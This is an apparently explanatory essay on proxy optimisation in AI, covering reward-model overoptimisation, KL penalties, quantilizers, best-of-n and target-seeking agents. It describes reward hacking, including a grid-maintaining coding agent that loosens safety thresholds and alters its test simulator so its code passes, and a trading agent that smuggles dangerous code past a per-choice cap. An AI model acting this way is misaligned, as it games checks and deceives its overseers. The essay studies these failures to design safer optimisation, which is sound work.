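Stopping early, for example at x = 3.5, is better than either doing nothing or maximising the proxy. Most of the harm comes at the end, because each further gain in happiness sacrifices more beauty than the last. At x = 3.5, a small increase in happiness reduces beauty by about 1.3 times as much. This ratio rises to 4 at x = 4 and to 19 at the proxy's maximum. Going from x = 4 to x = 4.25 raises the proxy score by 6% and cuts true utility by 29%.

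The starting point matters too. If the world starts at (2, 2), with a true utility of 4, full maximisation raises that slightly, to 4.25. Minimal Balance holds, but Actual Balance does not, because the starting world is poor enough that a lot of happiness and no beauty is an improvement. Stopping at 3.5 would still have been far better.

Neth also calculates how much true utility is lost by maximising the proxy. Compared with the best achievable state, the loss is about 2.4. If measuring beauty as well would reduce utility by less than that, it is better to measure it and maximise true utility. Compared with the starting point, maximising the proxy loses 1.75 from (3, 3) and gains 0.25 from (2, 2).

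The 2ε bound holds in this world, but it is too loose to be much use. Adding 2.12 to the proxy changes none of the system's choices and brings the proxy within about 2.12 of true utility everywhere. The bound then limits the loss to about 4.25, nearly two thirds of the best achievable utility.

Neth's results concern the end state of optimisation. Without further assumptions about how optimisation reaches that state, they don't show when the harm begins, and true utility could start to fall immediately. The results therefore support stopping at some point, but designers can't use them alone to decide when.

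Adding the missing features to the proxy may not be enough. The Dovetail researchers consider an AI that runs a restaurant and correctly values both the number of meals it serves and the satisfaction of its customers. If it trades these off at the wrong rate, it may serve as many cheap meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction entirely. They prove more generally that a proxy that rewards all the right features can lead to the worst of the states in which no feature can improve without another getting worse. This is usually less bad than the outcome with a missing feature, because the system only gives up some of one feature to gain more of another.

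### How much information a safe goal needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) estimates how much information about human preferences an AI would need in order to avoid these failures. The paper studies consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about, so its argument doesn't cover objectives that reward an AI for imitating human actions. It assumes that the agent knows how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

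Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorance. An uninformed policy contains no information about the environment or about what the designers want. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network follows such a policy, and would probably fall over and lie there. They call the average true reward of the best uninformed policy the "contemporary value".

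If a superintelligent robot maximised a reward function that contained no information about what the designers want, such as an untrained reward model, it would skilfully rearrange the world into something that probably nobody values. The primordial value is the average true reward from the best uninformed reward function. Marklund and colleagues have in mind situations where this is much lower than the contemporary value, so skilful pursuit of an arbitrary goal is much worse than incompetence.

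Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, which must lie between these two values and exceed the primordial value by at least half a standard deviation of the reward. This definition is broader than the everyday meaning. For example, if the threshold equals the contemporary value, an AI's performance is catastrophic even if it is only slightly worse than that of the robot on the floor.

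As a more realistic example, they describe a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its proxy rewards it for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then modifies the simulator so its code still passes the tests. The grid has fewer outages but is at risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew of them, but there may be too many others to list.

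#### The lower bound

The main theorem gives the minimum number of bits of information about the designers' preferences that a safe proxy must contain. Marklund and colleagues explain it with a simplified case in which every outcome is either safe or unsafe. A fraction p of outcomes are safe, and the agent can bring about only a fraction a of them. The designers don't know in advance which ones.

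Imagine that someone sorts the outcomes into 1/a piles at random, and that only one pile will turn out to be attainable. The agent will bring about whichever outcome in that pile has the highest proxy reward. Because the designers don't know which pile it will be, they need a proxy whose favourite outcome is usually safe in all of them. If the agent must reach a safe outcome with probability v, the proxy needs at least

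(1/a) · [ v log₂(v/p) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − p)) ]

bits of information. The part in square brackets is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability v and one that lands heads with probability p. It is the price of making the favourite in one pile safe, and 1/a is the number of piles. The general theorem has the same form. It puts the safety threshold in place of v, the primordial value plus half a standard deviation in place of p, and the attainability of the most attainable outcome in place of a.

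For example, suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, one outcome in a billion is attainable, and the agent must be safe at least half the time. Each pile then needs about 4 bits, so the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte.

That is a lot of human feedback, but it is not obviously impossible to collect. Marklund and colleagues estimate a much larger amount for their coding agent. They suggest that specifying one outcome, with all its future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that the designers might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

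However, the information required per pile depends on how many bits it takes to pick out a safe outcome, which may be far fewer than it takes to describe one in full. That number grows only with the logarithm of how rare safe outcomes are. Even if just one outcome in 10³⁰ were safe, each pile in the example would require about 49 bits, and the total would be about 6 gigabytes. Safe outcomes would have to be vastly rarer than that for each pile to require terabytes. Attainable outcomes could also be much rarer than one in a billion, which would raise the total. Nobody has measured how rare safe or attainable outcomes are for a real system, so the theorem establishes how the requirement grows but not that it is prohibitive.

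#### Independent rewards and a fixed goal

The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing the reward of one outcome doesn't help predict the reward of any other. Real preferences are much more regular. Someone who dislikes a blackout on Monday will also dislike one on Tuesday, and a reward model can learn this from a few examples.

Marklund and colleagues partly relax the assumption by grouping outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, and different cells are still independent. The bound keeps its form but depends on how easily the agent can reach a cell. They argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes should be about equally easy to reach. If an agent can reach either all of a cell or none of it, the cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome.

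This argument is weaker for broad cells. A competent grid operator can nearly always bring about some sequence of sensor readings in which the lights stay on, though no operator could bring about one exact sequence. The designers would need few alternatives, and the bound would be small, if people valued all of those sequences equally, but people don't, because the operator might keep the lights on by dangerous means. How much information a safe goal needs therefore depends on how well knowledge about familiar outcomes carries over to strange ones, and the theorem does not settle this.

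Marklund and colleagues also assume that the designers' preferences are independent of what is attainable. Human preferences developed in a particular world, so the two may well be related.

Finally, the designers must specify the goal once, before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could do better if it kept learning what people want, because it could ask about the outcomes within its reach. In the picture with the piles, it would need a safe favourite in only one pile.

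In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people can likewise gain utility by updating the proxy as the world changes. Their method tracks the features that currently matter most and least relative to the resources they require, and holds the others constant. Neth objects that this requires people to be able to measure every feature, when they used a proxy because the features were hard to measure.

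The theorem also concerns agents that actually maximise a proxy. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a trained network with frozen weights does not explicitly do this, and they leave open when it would behave as if it did.

### Goldilocks' Law

If designers can't supply enough information, they can still limit how hard the agent optimises. Marklund and colleagues prove that optimising a poor proxy to a limited extent can be better than not optimising at all, a result they call Goldilocks' Law.

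The agent starts from a base distribution P₀, which gives equal probability to each of the best uninformed policies. It then chooses the distribution P that maximises

λ · (expected proxy reward) − KL(P‖P₀).

The number λ sets the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent stays at the base distribution, and as λ grows it approaches full maximisation. In between, it makes each policy more or less likely according to its expected proxy reward f(π):

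P(π) is proportional to P₀(π) · exp(λ f(π)).

According to the theorem, the agent can do better than the contemporary value however few bits of information the designers can supply, for some proxy containing no more than that many bits and some pressure λ above zero. The only condition is that the base policies sometimes differ in how good they really are, because otherwise the agent would gain nothing by choosing between them.

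To prove this, Marklund and colleagues construct a proxy by multiplying the true reward by a small number η and adding random noise unrelated to it. A smaller η makes the proxy less informative. They then calculate that, as the pressure first rises above zero, true value changes at a rate of η times the average variance of true value among the base policies. This rate is positive, so a small enough amount of pressure increases true value.

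The gain can be tiny. Suppose there are two equally likely base policies, with true values of 0.6 and 0.4, and η is 0.1. The variance is 0.01, so true value at first rises by only 0.001 for each unit of λ. More pressure never does harm in this example, because the better policy is always slightly more likely to have the higher proxy score. The proof of Goldilocks' Law shows only that value rises at the start. The eventual fall has to come from the information bound, so it depends on that bound's assumptions.

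The theorem also concerns only one convenient proxy, whose errors are pure noise and don't favour bad policies over good ones. Designers who already have a proxy need to know whether optimising it slightly would help. A step in the proof shows that true value rises at first if proxy and true rewards are positively correlated across policies in the base distribution, and falls if they are negatively correlated. Developers could check this correlation for a language model by sampling ordinary outputs and asking people to judge them carefully.

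Such a check would justify optimising the proxy only slightly. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a positive correlation between a proxy and its target in some reference set does not show that maximising the proxy will maximise the target. Neither the check nor the theorem gives designers the right value of λ, because that value depends on how the proxy behaves where they have not yet sampled.

### Rare and enormous errors

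The KL penalty in Goldilocks' Law is close to one that many developers use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the proxy is a reward model, they train a language model to maximise

average proxy score − β · KL(P‖B).

Here P is the trained model's behaviour, B is the base model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that keeping the trained model close to the base can completely fail to limit how much it exploits the reward model's errors if very large errors are not rare enough.

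A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Wealth has a heavy tail and height does not, which is why many people are a hundred times richer than the average person but nobody is even twice as tall.

Suppose the base model's outputs have heavy-tailed proxy scores, which exceed any threshold t above 1 with probability t⁻³. The average score is 1.5. Now change the model so that it produces outputs scoring above a chosen threshold t with probability 10/t, and otherwise behaves as before.

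| Threshold t | Base probability of exceeding t | New probability | New average proxy score | KL divergence from the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 100 | 16.5 | 0.22 bits |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10¹² | 1 in 1,000 | 16.5 | 0.028 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 16.5 | 0.0004 bits |

In every row, the average score is eleven times what it was, while the divergence shrinks towards zero from one row to the next. Replacing 10 with a larger number could raise the score to any level, and a high enough threshold would still make the divergence negligible. The KL divergence is an average, so a change to one output in 100,000 barely affects it.

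People who use the changed model gain almost nothing. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true utility does not itself have a heavy tail, its average must approach the base model's average as the divergence goes to zero. Nearly all the outputs are the same as before, and the reward model scores the few new ones far too highly.

With a light tail, this trick requires a large KL divergence. If the probability of exceeding t were e⁻ᵗ, producing outputs above t with probability 10/t would take about 14 bits, whether t was a thousand or a million. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes true utility grow without limit.

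#### Choosing from the top scores

The tail of the errors matters in the same way when a system picks an option above some proxy score, as a satisficer might. Suppose the errors are independent of true utility and have a sufficiently heavier tail. Kwa and colleagues show that as the threshold rises, the average true utility of the options above it then returns to the average for all options, because the highest scores are almost entirely due to error.

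El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when true utility is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors follow a power law, such as the t⁻³ in the example, stricter selection first raises the true utility of the selected options and then sharply lowers it. Worse options need larger errors to pass a high threshold, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the further the actual error tends to exceed it. The very highest scores therefore tend to belong to worse options.

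They derive a rough rule for how strict the selection can safely be in such cases. If the proxy and true utility have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than about the top half can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is about the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures do not hold for all distributions. With normally distributed errors the proxy remains useful under much stricter selection, and if true utility has a heavier tail than the errors, the proxy becomes an excellent guide to true utility among the highest-scoring options.

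#### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores from two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on the small language model Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random text fragments, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although the results for Starling on random text were ambiguous.

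Because random samples rarely reach the extremes, the researchers also used a search algorithm to find texts that Starling scored as highly as possible. A model that produced the best of these texts 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average score, which is very little for about 19 bits of divergence. However, the search covered only a tiny part of all possible texts, so it can't rule out much higher scores.

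Experiments have found that reward models can be overoptimised even when their errors have light tails. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because the errors depend on true utility. For example, if a reward model makes errors only on mediocre answers, and those errors are large enough, the highest-scoring answers will all be mediocre, however light the tail is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that dependence can do far more harm when tails are heavy. If the errors have the heaviest tails on the worst options, stricter selection can drive true utility down without limit, even if the errors average zero at every level of true utility.

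The heavy-tail theorem, like the spike and Goldilocks' Law, is an existence proof. Some policies have a high proxy score, a tiny divergence and no true gain, but training won't necessarily find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, under an ordinary KL penalty, the proxy score and the divergence would both keep growing, which might allow true utility to grow too.

They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed value, as some developers do. Suppose a model can change how good its answers are, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme the exploits are. Once its average score is high, making the exploits more extreme raises the score further with the least added divergence. Because the total divergence is fixed, the quality of its ordinary answers falls to make room for this.

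Developers can prevent this failure by capping the reward, so that no single output can score a million. This works well if the extreme scores are all errors, but sometimes they are real. For example, the profits of a trading system have a heavy tail, and a system with a capped reward would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

Another option is to limit how much more likely any output can become, instead of limiting KL divergence, which is an average. In the last row of the table, the changed model is 10¹³ times as likely as the base model to produce an output above the threshold, yet its KL divergence is only 0.0004 bits. A quantilizer with q set to 0.01 could make such an output at most 100 times as likely as it is under the base model.

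## Proofs about agents that stop short of the best option

A quantilizer can cap how much more likely any action becomes because of the way it chooses. Write B(a) for the probability of an action a under the base distribution and U(a) for its proxy score. The quantilizer

1. ranks the actions by proxy score, from highest to lowest;
2. goes down the list, adding up base probabilities, until the total reaches q;
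3. drops every action below that point;
4. divides the probabilities of the remaining actions by q, so that they add up to 1, and picks one at random.

If an action straddles the cut-off, the quantilizer keeps just enough of that action's probability to bring the total to q. Suppose painters use a roller on 60% of cars, a spray gun on 30% and a brush on 10%, and the proxy ranks the brush first and the roller last. With q = 0.25, the quantilizer keeps all of the brush's 10% and half of the spray gun's 30%. Dividing these shares by 0.25 means it uses the brush 40% of the time and the spray gun 60%.

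With q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser, but it still considers only actions that the base distribution includes.

### Why hidden costs grow by at most 1/q

An action's new probability Q(a) is B(a)/q if the quantilizer kept all of it, zero if it dropped the action, and something in between at the cut-off. So for every action

Q(a) ≤ B(a)/q.

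Now suppose that each action has a hidden cost c(a), some harm that the proxy ignores. The cost can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ B(a)·c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's average hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the average hidden cost of ordinary behaviour. If painters do an average of €2 of unnoticed damage per job, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does an average of at most €20. The inequality also covers rare disasters. Let c be 1 for a job that burns down the garage and 0 for any other job. If painters burn down the garage in one job in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so in at most one job in 10,000.

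The designers don't need to know what the hidden costs are, because the argument works for every possible c. They only need to know that ordinary behaviour would still be tolerable if its average harm were 1/q times as large.

Taylor also proved an optimality theorem, which *Explained Simply*, a discussion on LessWrong, paraphrases: if designers know only that the hidden cost's average under the base is limited, quantilizing gives the highest proxy score for any given limit on the worst-case cost.

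To prove this, suppose another agent makes one action, such as hiring a crane, more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base. If all of the hidden cost lies in hiring cranes, the agent's average cost will be more than 1/q times the base's. So an agent that offers the quantilizer's guarantee can't exceed that 1/q limit for any action. To get the highest proxy score within the limit, it should give the top-scoring action as much probability as the limit allows, then do the same for each next-best action in turn until no probability is left, which is what a quantilizer does.

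The guarantee therefore depends on the random choice. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) considers agents that add a reward for imitating people to the proxy score, then take the action with the highest total. If actions vary continuously, like the angle of a robot's arm, the base distribution gives each exact angle a probability of zero. An agent that always picks one exact angle therefore exceeds any cap, and its hidden loss has no limit.

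These are worst cases, in which an adversary places the harm after seeing what the agent does. A real arm that does damage at 31.4 degrees probably does damage at 31.3 degrees too, so ordinary behaviour would have revealed some of the harm. The theorem ranks methods by their guarantees, and a method with no guarantee may still work well in practice.

### A model with three possible answers

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example small enough to calculate by hand, in which a language model has three possible answers to a prompt. The proxy is a weighted average of true quality (60%) and a feature that human judges happened to reward but that is unrelated to quality (40%). One rare answer has a lot of that feature.

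| Answer | Base probability | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Hack | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy looks reliable on ordinary answers, where its correlation with true quality is about 0.88, but the worst answer has the highest score. Gans uses the example to show that training with a KL penalty drives quality down to 0.40 as the penalty weakens. The effects of a quantilizer and of best-of-n can be calculated from the same numbers.

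| Method | Chance of the hack | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 4% | 0.621 | 0.88 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 20% | 0.624 | 0.80 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.05 | 40% | 0.628 | 0.70 |
| Maximiser | 100% | 0.640 | 0.40 |
| Best-of-2 | 4% | 0.587 | 0.81 |
| Best-of-10 | 18% | 0.624 | 0.81 |
| Best-of-50 | 64% | 0.633 | 0.58 |

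In the row for q = 0.5, the quantilizer first takes the hack, which has the highest score and a base probability of 0.02. It then takes 0.48 of the good answer's 0.49 base probability, for a total of 0.5. Dividing by 0.5 gives the hack a probability of 4% and the good answer 96%, so the average quality is 0.04 × 0.4 + 0.96 × 0.9 = 0.88.

Nearly all of the benefit comes from dropping the mediocre answer, which takes very little optimisation. Going from q = 0.5 to full maximisation raises the proxy score by another 3% and cuts true quality by more than half. If q is below about 0.06, the quantilizer does worse than the base model. At q = 0.05, the hack is exactly 20 times as likely as under the base model, an increase that the guarantee allows but that is too large here.

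KL-penalised training follows a similar path. As the penalty weakens, average quality rises to about 0.86 and then falls towards 0.40.

### Best-of-n obeys a similar cap

Best-of-n sampling can select an answer a only if a is among the n answers drawn, and the chance of that is at most n·B(a). So no answer becomes more than n times as likely as it was, and the average hidden cost grows by at most a factor of n, which plays the same role here as 1/q.

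The argument extends to the practical version of a quantilizer, which draws N options and picks one of the top m at random. An option a appears N·B(a) times on average, and each copy has at most a 1/m chance of being picked, so no option becomes more than N/m times as likely as it is under B. For the car-painting AI that picks one of the best ten plans out of a thousand, the cap is 100, the same as for an ideal quantilizer with q = 0.01.

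For the same cap, a quantilizer makes better use of the proxy. Best-of-2 and the quantilizer with q = 0.5 both produce Gans's hack about 4% of the time, but best-of-2 also gives the mediocre answer 24% of the time, when it draws that answer twice.

The cap protects against very little when n is large. At n = 50, it would allow the hack to appear every time, and the hack appears 64% of the time. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes keeping the selection rule but subtracting a penalty from the scores of answers that look atypical, where the reward model is least reliable.

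A quantilizer also needs more samples as q shrinks, and it needs about a million per decision when q is one in a million. In principle, developers could instead train a network to act like a quantilizer directly. They would give a reward of zero to every output above the proxy cut-off and a huge negative reward to every output below it. The behaviour that maximises this reward minus the KL divergence from the base model is very close to a quantilizer, because it keeps the base model's proportions among the acceptable outputs and almost never produces the others.

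Real training might not find that behaviour. In a discussion in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, one participant said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than something people could build.

### Which errors in the proxy the guarantee covers

So far the proxy has left out only costs. It might also leave out benefits, and Carey shows that this changes which agent is safest. Write true utility as

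V(a) = U(a) + I(a),

where I(a) is everything the proxy misses, good or bad. Carey assumes that people may leave something out of the proxy as long as their own behaviour takes care of it. Formally, the average of I over the base distribution is no lower than −k, for some small number k. The best guarantee then depends on how large hidden harms and benefits can be for a single action.

| Limits on what the proxy misses | Agent with the best guarantee | Average true utility is at least |
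|---|---|---|
| Benefits at most c, harms unlimited | Quantilizer | average proxy score of the top fraction q, minus k/q, minus c(1 − q)/q |
| Harms at most c, benefits unlimited | Maximiser or imitator, whichever promises more | highest proxy score minus c, or the base's average proxy score minus k |
| Both unlimited | Imitator | the base's average proxy score minus k |

Suppose ordinary actions have an average proxy score of 5, the top tenth average 8, the best possible action scores 10, and hidden losses lower the average value of ordinary actions by at most k = 0.2. If there are no hidden benefits, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a guaranteed average value of at least 8 − 0.2/0.1 = 6, compared with 4.8 for imitation. A maximiser has no useful guarantee, because if people take the top-scoring action only once in a million times, that action could carry a hidden loss of 200,000 without lowering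 the average for ordinary actions by more than 0.2.

Suppose instead that hidden harm can never exceed 4 but hidden benefits have no limit. The maximiser is guaranteed at least 10 − 4 = 6, and the imitator still has 4.8. The quantilizer is guaranteed only 4, because every action in the top tenth might carry the full harm of 4 while hidden benefits elsewhere keep the base's average up. Its proxy score is lower than the maximiser's, and it has no extra protection against hidden harm.

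If neither harms nor benefits have a limit, any departure from imitation could be ruinous. For example, each action in the top tenth might hide a harm of 900, and each of the others a hidden benefit of 100. These cancel out on average, so people acting as usual would see nothing wrong. But the quantilizer takes only actions from the top tenth, so it ends up with 8 − 900 = −892.

This third case reasonably describes actions with far-reaching consequences. A small delay in a painter's day might set off a chain of events that ends very well or very badly, and these effects cancel out across all painters. A quantilizer could keep most of the bad effects and lose the good ones. MIRI's notice about Taylor's paper likewise mentions poor behaviour when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

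In an accompanying essay, *When to use quantilization* (2019), Carey asks which case fits reality. An AI acting with full autonomy could do astronomical good or harm, so only imitation would have a guarantee. Imitation is safe in theory, but at best it produces a system that thinks like a person but faster.

Quantilizing might suit narrower tasks under several conditions. Doing slightly better than a human must be enough. Everything important must be reflected either in the proxy or in the way people already do the task, and the AI must not make huge unseen benefits rarer. The proxy must also rise steeply enough among fairly common actions to justify departing from imitation. Carey thought it unsettled whether any really important task meets these conditions.

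The theorems also predict ordinary performance poorly. In Carey's simulations, quantilizers did best on a task where they had no guarantee.

### Many small choices

The cap applies to a single decision, so an agent that quantilizes repeatedly can exceed it over a series of decisions. With q = 0.5, each choice becomes at most twice as likely as before, but a particular sequence of ten choices can become 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely. For example, an occasional aggressive order from a trader does little harm, but ten in a row might start a panic. An agent that always picks from the more aggressive half of ordinary orders would place ten in a row every time.

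Quantilizing each choice separately can make a harmful outcome much more likely than quantilizing the whole plan would. Suppose an agent picks two numbers between 0 and 1, wants a large sum, and starts from a base distribution in which all numbers are equally likely. If it uses q = 1/8 for each number separately, both will lie between 0.875 and 1. The base distribution produces such a pair once in 64 tries, so any harm peculiar to those pairs becomes 64 times as likely. If the agent instead ranks whole pairs and picks from the best eighth, it accepts any pair with a sum of at least 1.5, and no pair becomes more than eight times as likely.

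When an agent makes choices separately, each choice does at most 1/q times the ordinary harm. If harm adds up from one choice to the next, as with paint dripped on a driveway, the total is also at most 1/q times the ordinary total. This limit on the total can fail when the harm depends on the combination of choices.

An extreme example is a program that buys or sells one share every minute and normally decides by tossing a coin. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million trades it runs the result as software. By choosing its trades, the program could write dangerous code one digit at a time without making any single trade more than twice as likely as it would be under a coin toss.

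Quantilizing whole plans avoids this but leaves much less room for improvement. With q = 0.001, an agent picks a plan that is better than about 999 in 1,000 ordinary plans. That is roughly ten bits of selection, equivalent to ten yes-or-no choices. If the plan has a thousand steps, that is only a hundredth of a bit per step, so most steps look ordinary. With human plans as the base, the agent would be very roughly as good as the best of a thousand people, which is useful but hardly superhuman.

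Ranking whole plans also takes too much computation. According to SatisfIA, a research project on agents that pursue targets instead of maximising, the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of situations an agent may face. An agent that had to scan a large share of those policies could not cope with a complex environment.

An intermediate method is to limit how much more often the agent visits any state of the world than the base policy would. This works if the hidden harm depends only on which states the agent passes through, and the harms of those states add up. In a finite world whose workings the agent knows, a computer can find the best policy within this limit in time polynomial in the size of the problem, much as in ordinary planning. The difficulty is describing the states in enough detail to capture the harm. For the share-trading program, the description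 would have to include the contents of the other computer's file, and the designers may not know that the file exists.

### When the harm is already in the base

All of these guarantees are relative to the base distribution. Suppose 1% of a firm's trades earn exceptional profits, and all of those trades are fraudulent. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that ranks trades by profit will commit fraud every time. This stays within the cap, because fraud is exactly 100 times as common as in the base distribution.

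No choice of q works well if high scores always come with serious harm, because a small q selects the frauds and a large q selects mostly mediocre trades. The proxy is arguably to blame in this case, since any agent that seriously pursued profit would do badly. Perhaps more often, honest trades make up most of the good results and frauds make up most of the extreme ones. Some middle value of q then works, but the designers have to find it.

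The people who set the task can make a safe outcome more likely by ensuring that there is a safe way to score well. For example, they could cap the score at one paper clip and leave the AI some steel, a means of heating it and a pair of robot arms. Anyone inspecting the equipment could tell that it was enough to make a paper clip in an ordinary way. There would then probably be many similar safe plans that score close to the maximum, and a quantilizer would be likely to choose one of them.

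With such a cap, the designers could also replace the top fraction of the base with all plans that score within a few per cent of the maximum. This avoids mediocre plans even if the base contains many of them. The rule is more dangerous without a cap, because a few harmful plans may score so far above the rest that they are the only ones within a few per cent of the maximum.

The base is also usually a model trained on examples of human behaviour, and the guarantee applies to the model. Suppose real painters set fire to a garage once in a billion jobs, but a model trained on only a few thousand jobs estimates the chance at one in 10,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 may then start a fire in one job out of a hundred. Models are least reliable about rare actions because their training data contains few examples of them, and a small q can make those actions much more common.

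### Setting q from the proxy's reliability

In principle, designers could choose q by deciding how much harm they can accept and dividing the base's average harm by that amount. But they seldom know how much hidden harm ordinary behaviour does. They can more easily measure the proxy's accuracy on ordinary behaviour and set q from that.

To do so, they take a sample of ordinary actions that played no part in training the proxy and have people judge them carefully. They then calculate how much the proxy overrates these actions on average, counting zero for any action it underrates. Call this average k. By the same argument as for hidden costs, the overrating can grow by at most 1/q, so a quantilizer's average true utility is at least

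(average proxy score of the top fraction q) − k/q.

A smaller q raises both the first term and the amount subtracted, so the designers pick the q that maximises the difference. Because they ignore cases where the proxy underrates an action, hidden benefits cannot mask hidden harms, although they could in Carey's third case. Ignoring these cases makes k larger, and k could be enormous for actions with far-reaching consequences.

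If the base's proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the top fraction q has an average score of 1 − q/2. The guarantee is then 1 − q/2 − k/q, where k is the proxy's average overestimate across the base, and it is highest at q = √(2k). With k = 0.02, the best q is 0.2 and the guarantee is 0.80, compared with 0.48 for imitation. With k = 0.005, the best q is 0.1 and the guarantee rises to 0.90. Halving the best q therefore requires a proxy that is four times as accurate. For the best q to be 0.01, the average overestimate would have to be 0.00005.

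In Gans's example, the proxy overrates only the hack, by 0.24, and the hack makes up 2% of ordinary answers, so k is 0.0048. The rule then recommends q = 0.51, which is also the value that gives the highest true quality. The true quality is 0.88, higher than the 0.61 the rule guarantees, because the guarantee doesn't count how much better the good answer is than its score.

The weak point is the estimate of k. If people judge 50 ordinary answers, there is a 36% chance that none of them is the hack. The proxy then seems never to overrate anything, and the rule leads to full maximisation, the worst possible choice. Designers can add a margin for statistical error, but they need to know how much the proxy can overrate a single answer, because without that limit the sample could always have missed a rarer answer that is overrated even more. The judges may also make the same mistakes as the proxy,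 in which case k measures only how far the proxy departs from human opinion.

A more elaborate version replaces the single proxy score with a range of plausible true values for each plan, each with a probability. It measures reliability by how surprising the true values of ordinary plans are on average, given those probabilities. Selection can increase this average surprise, suitably measured, by at most 1/q. The agent then chooses the mix of plans that does best under the worst value function within that limit.

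The result is often a quantilizer, but in some small simulated cases the agent also drops the plans with the highest estimates because those estimates are too uncertain. Dropping them would be a sensible way to treat Gans's hack if the model accounted for the uncertainty of its score.

A slightly smaller q always gives a slightly higher expected proxy score, so the people who run a system will be tempted to lower q a little at a time. They can resist this more easily if q is based on evidence rather than simply picked, because each reduction then has to come with a measured improvement in the proxy.

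### Satisficers

A satisficer's safety depends on how it comes across its options. If offers arrive at random and the threshold stays fixed, Simon's house seller is a quantilizer. The base distribution is the offers that buyers ordinarily make, and q is the share of those offers that meet the threshold. If one offer in twenty is good enough, the accepted offer is at most 20 times as likely to be of any given kind as an ordinary offer is.

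A satisficer that searches for options in some other way, like the one given the paper-clip order, has no such cap. It may even choose to build a maximiser to reach the threshold.

Fixing a threshold also differs from fixing q, even when the options come from the base. In Gans's example, a threshold of 0.60 accepts the good answer and the hack, which together make up 51% of ordinary answers, and their average quality is 0.88. A threshold of 0.63 accepts only the hack, so a slight increase in the threshold lowers q from 0.51 to 0.02 without warning. Designers who set q directly know the size of the cap in advance but not what score they will get.

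### Agents that aim for a target

A satisficer told to buy at least three apples may buy a lorry-load. SatisfIA, a project the mathematician Jobst Heitzig proposed in 2023, studies agents that have no reason to do this, because their goal is to hit a target and more is no better than less. The target, which the project calls an aspiration, can be an exact number or a range, such as 19 to 23 apples.

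*[Aspiration-based designs] 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* (2024) describes how such an agent can plan over many steps and still hit an exact target on average. Before it starts, the agent works out the lowest and highest average totals that it could reach from each state, and after each action in that state. The target has to lie between the two limits for the starting state. At each step, the agent then

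1. gives every available action its own target, which is the current target if the action can achieve it and otherwise the nearest total that the action can achieve;
2. picks one action whose target is no higher than the current one and another whose target is no lower;
3. chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that make the average of their targets equal to the current target;
4. carries out the chosen action, sees what happens, and sets a new target at the same relative position between the new state's limits as the action's target had between the action's limits.

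For example, a household robot has a target of 2.5 apples. It can walk to the market, take a bus that arrives before closing time only two times out of three, or stay at home. At the market it can buy three apples or six. Depending on how many it buys, it gets an average of 3 to 6 apples by walking and 2 to 4 by taking the bus. It gets none by staying at home.

The robot might consider walking and staying at home. The nearest it can get to 2.5 apples by walking is 3, so with probability 5/6 it walks and buys three apples, and otherwise it stays at home. It gets an average of 5/6 × 3 = 2.5 apples.

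The robot could also take the bus, which can achieve 2.5 exactly. That target lies a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so if the robot reaches the market in time, its new target lies a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, at 3.75. It therefore buys six apples with probability 1/4 and three otherwise. Since it arrives in time only two times out of three, the average is again 2.5.

Heitzig and colleagues prove that this always works as long as the agent's model of the world is correct and the first target is achievable. Neither the random choice between two actions nor the rescaling after each step changes the expected total. The agent needs to calculate only two limits for each state and action, so it doesn't have to search every possible plan.

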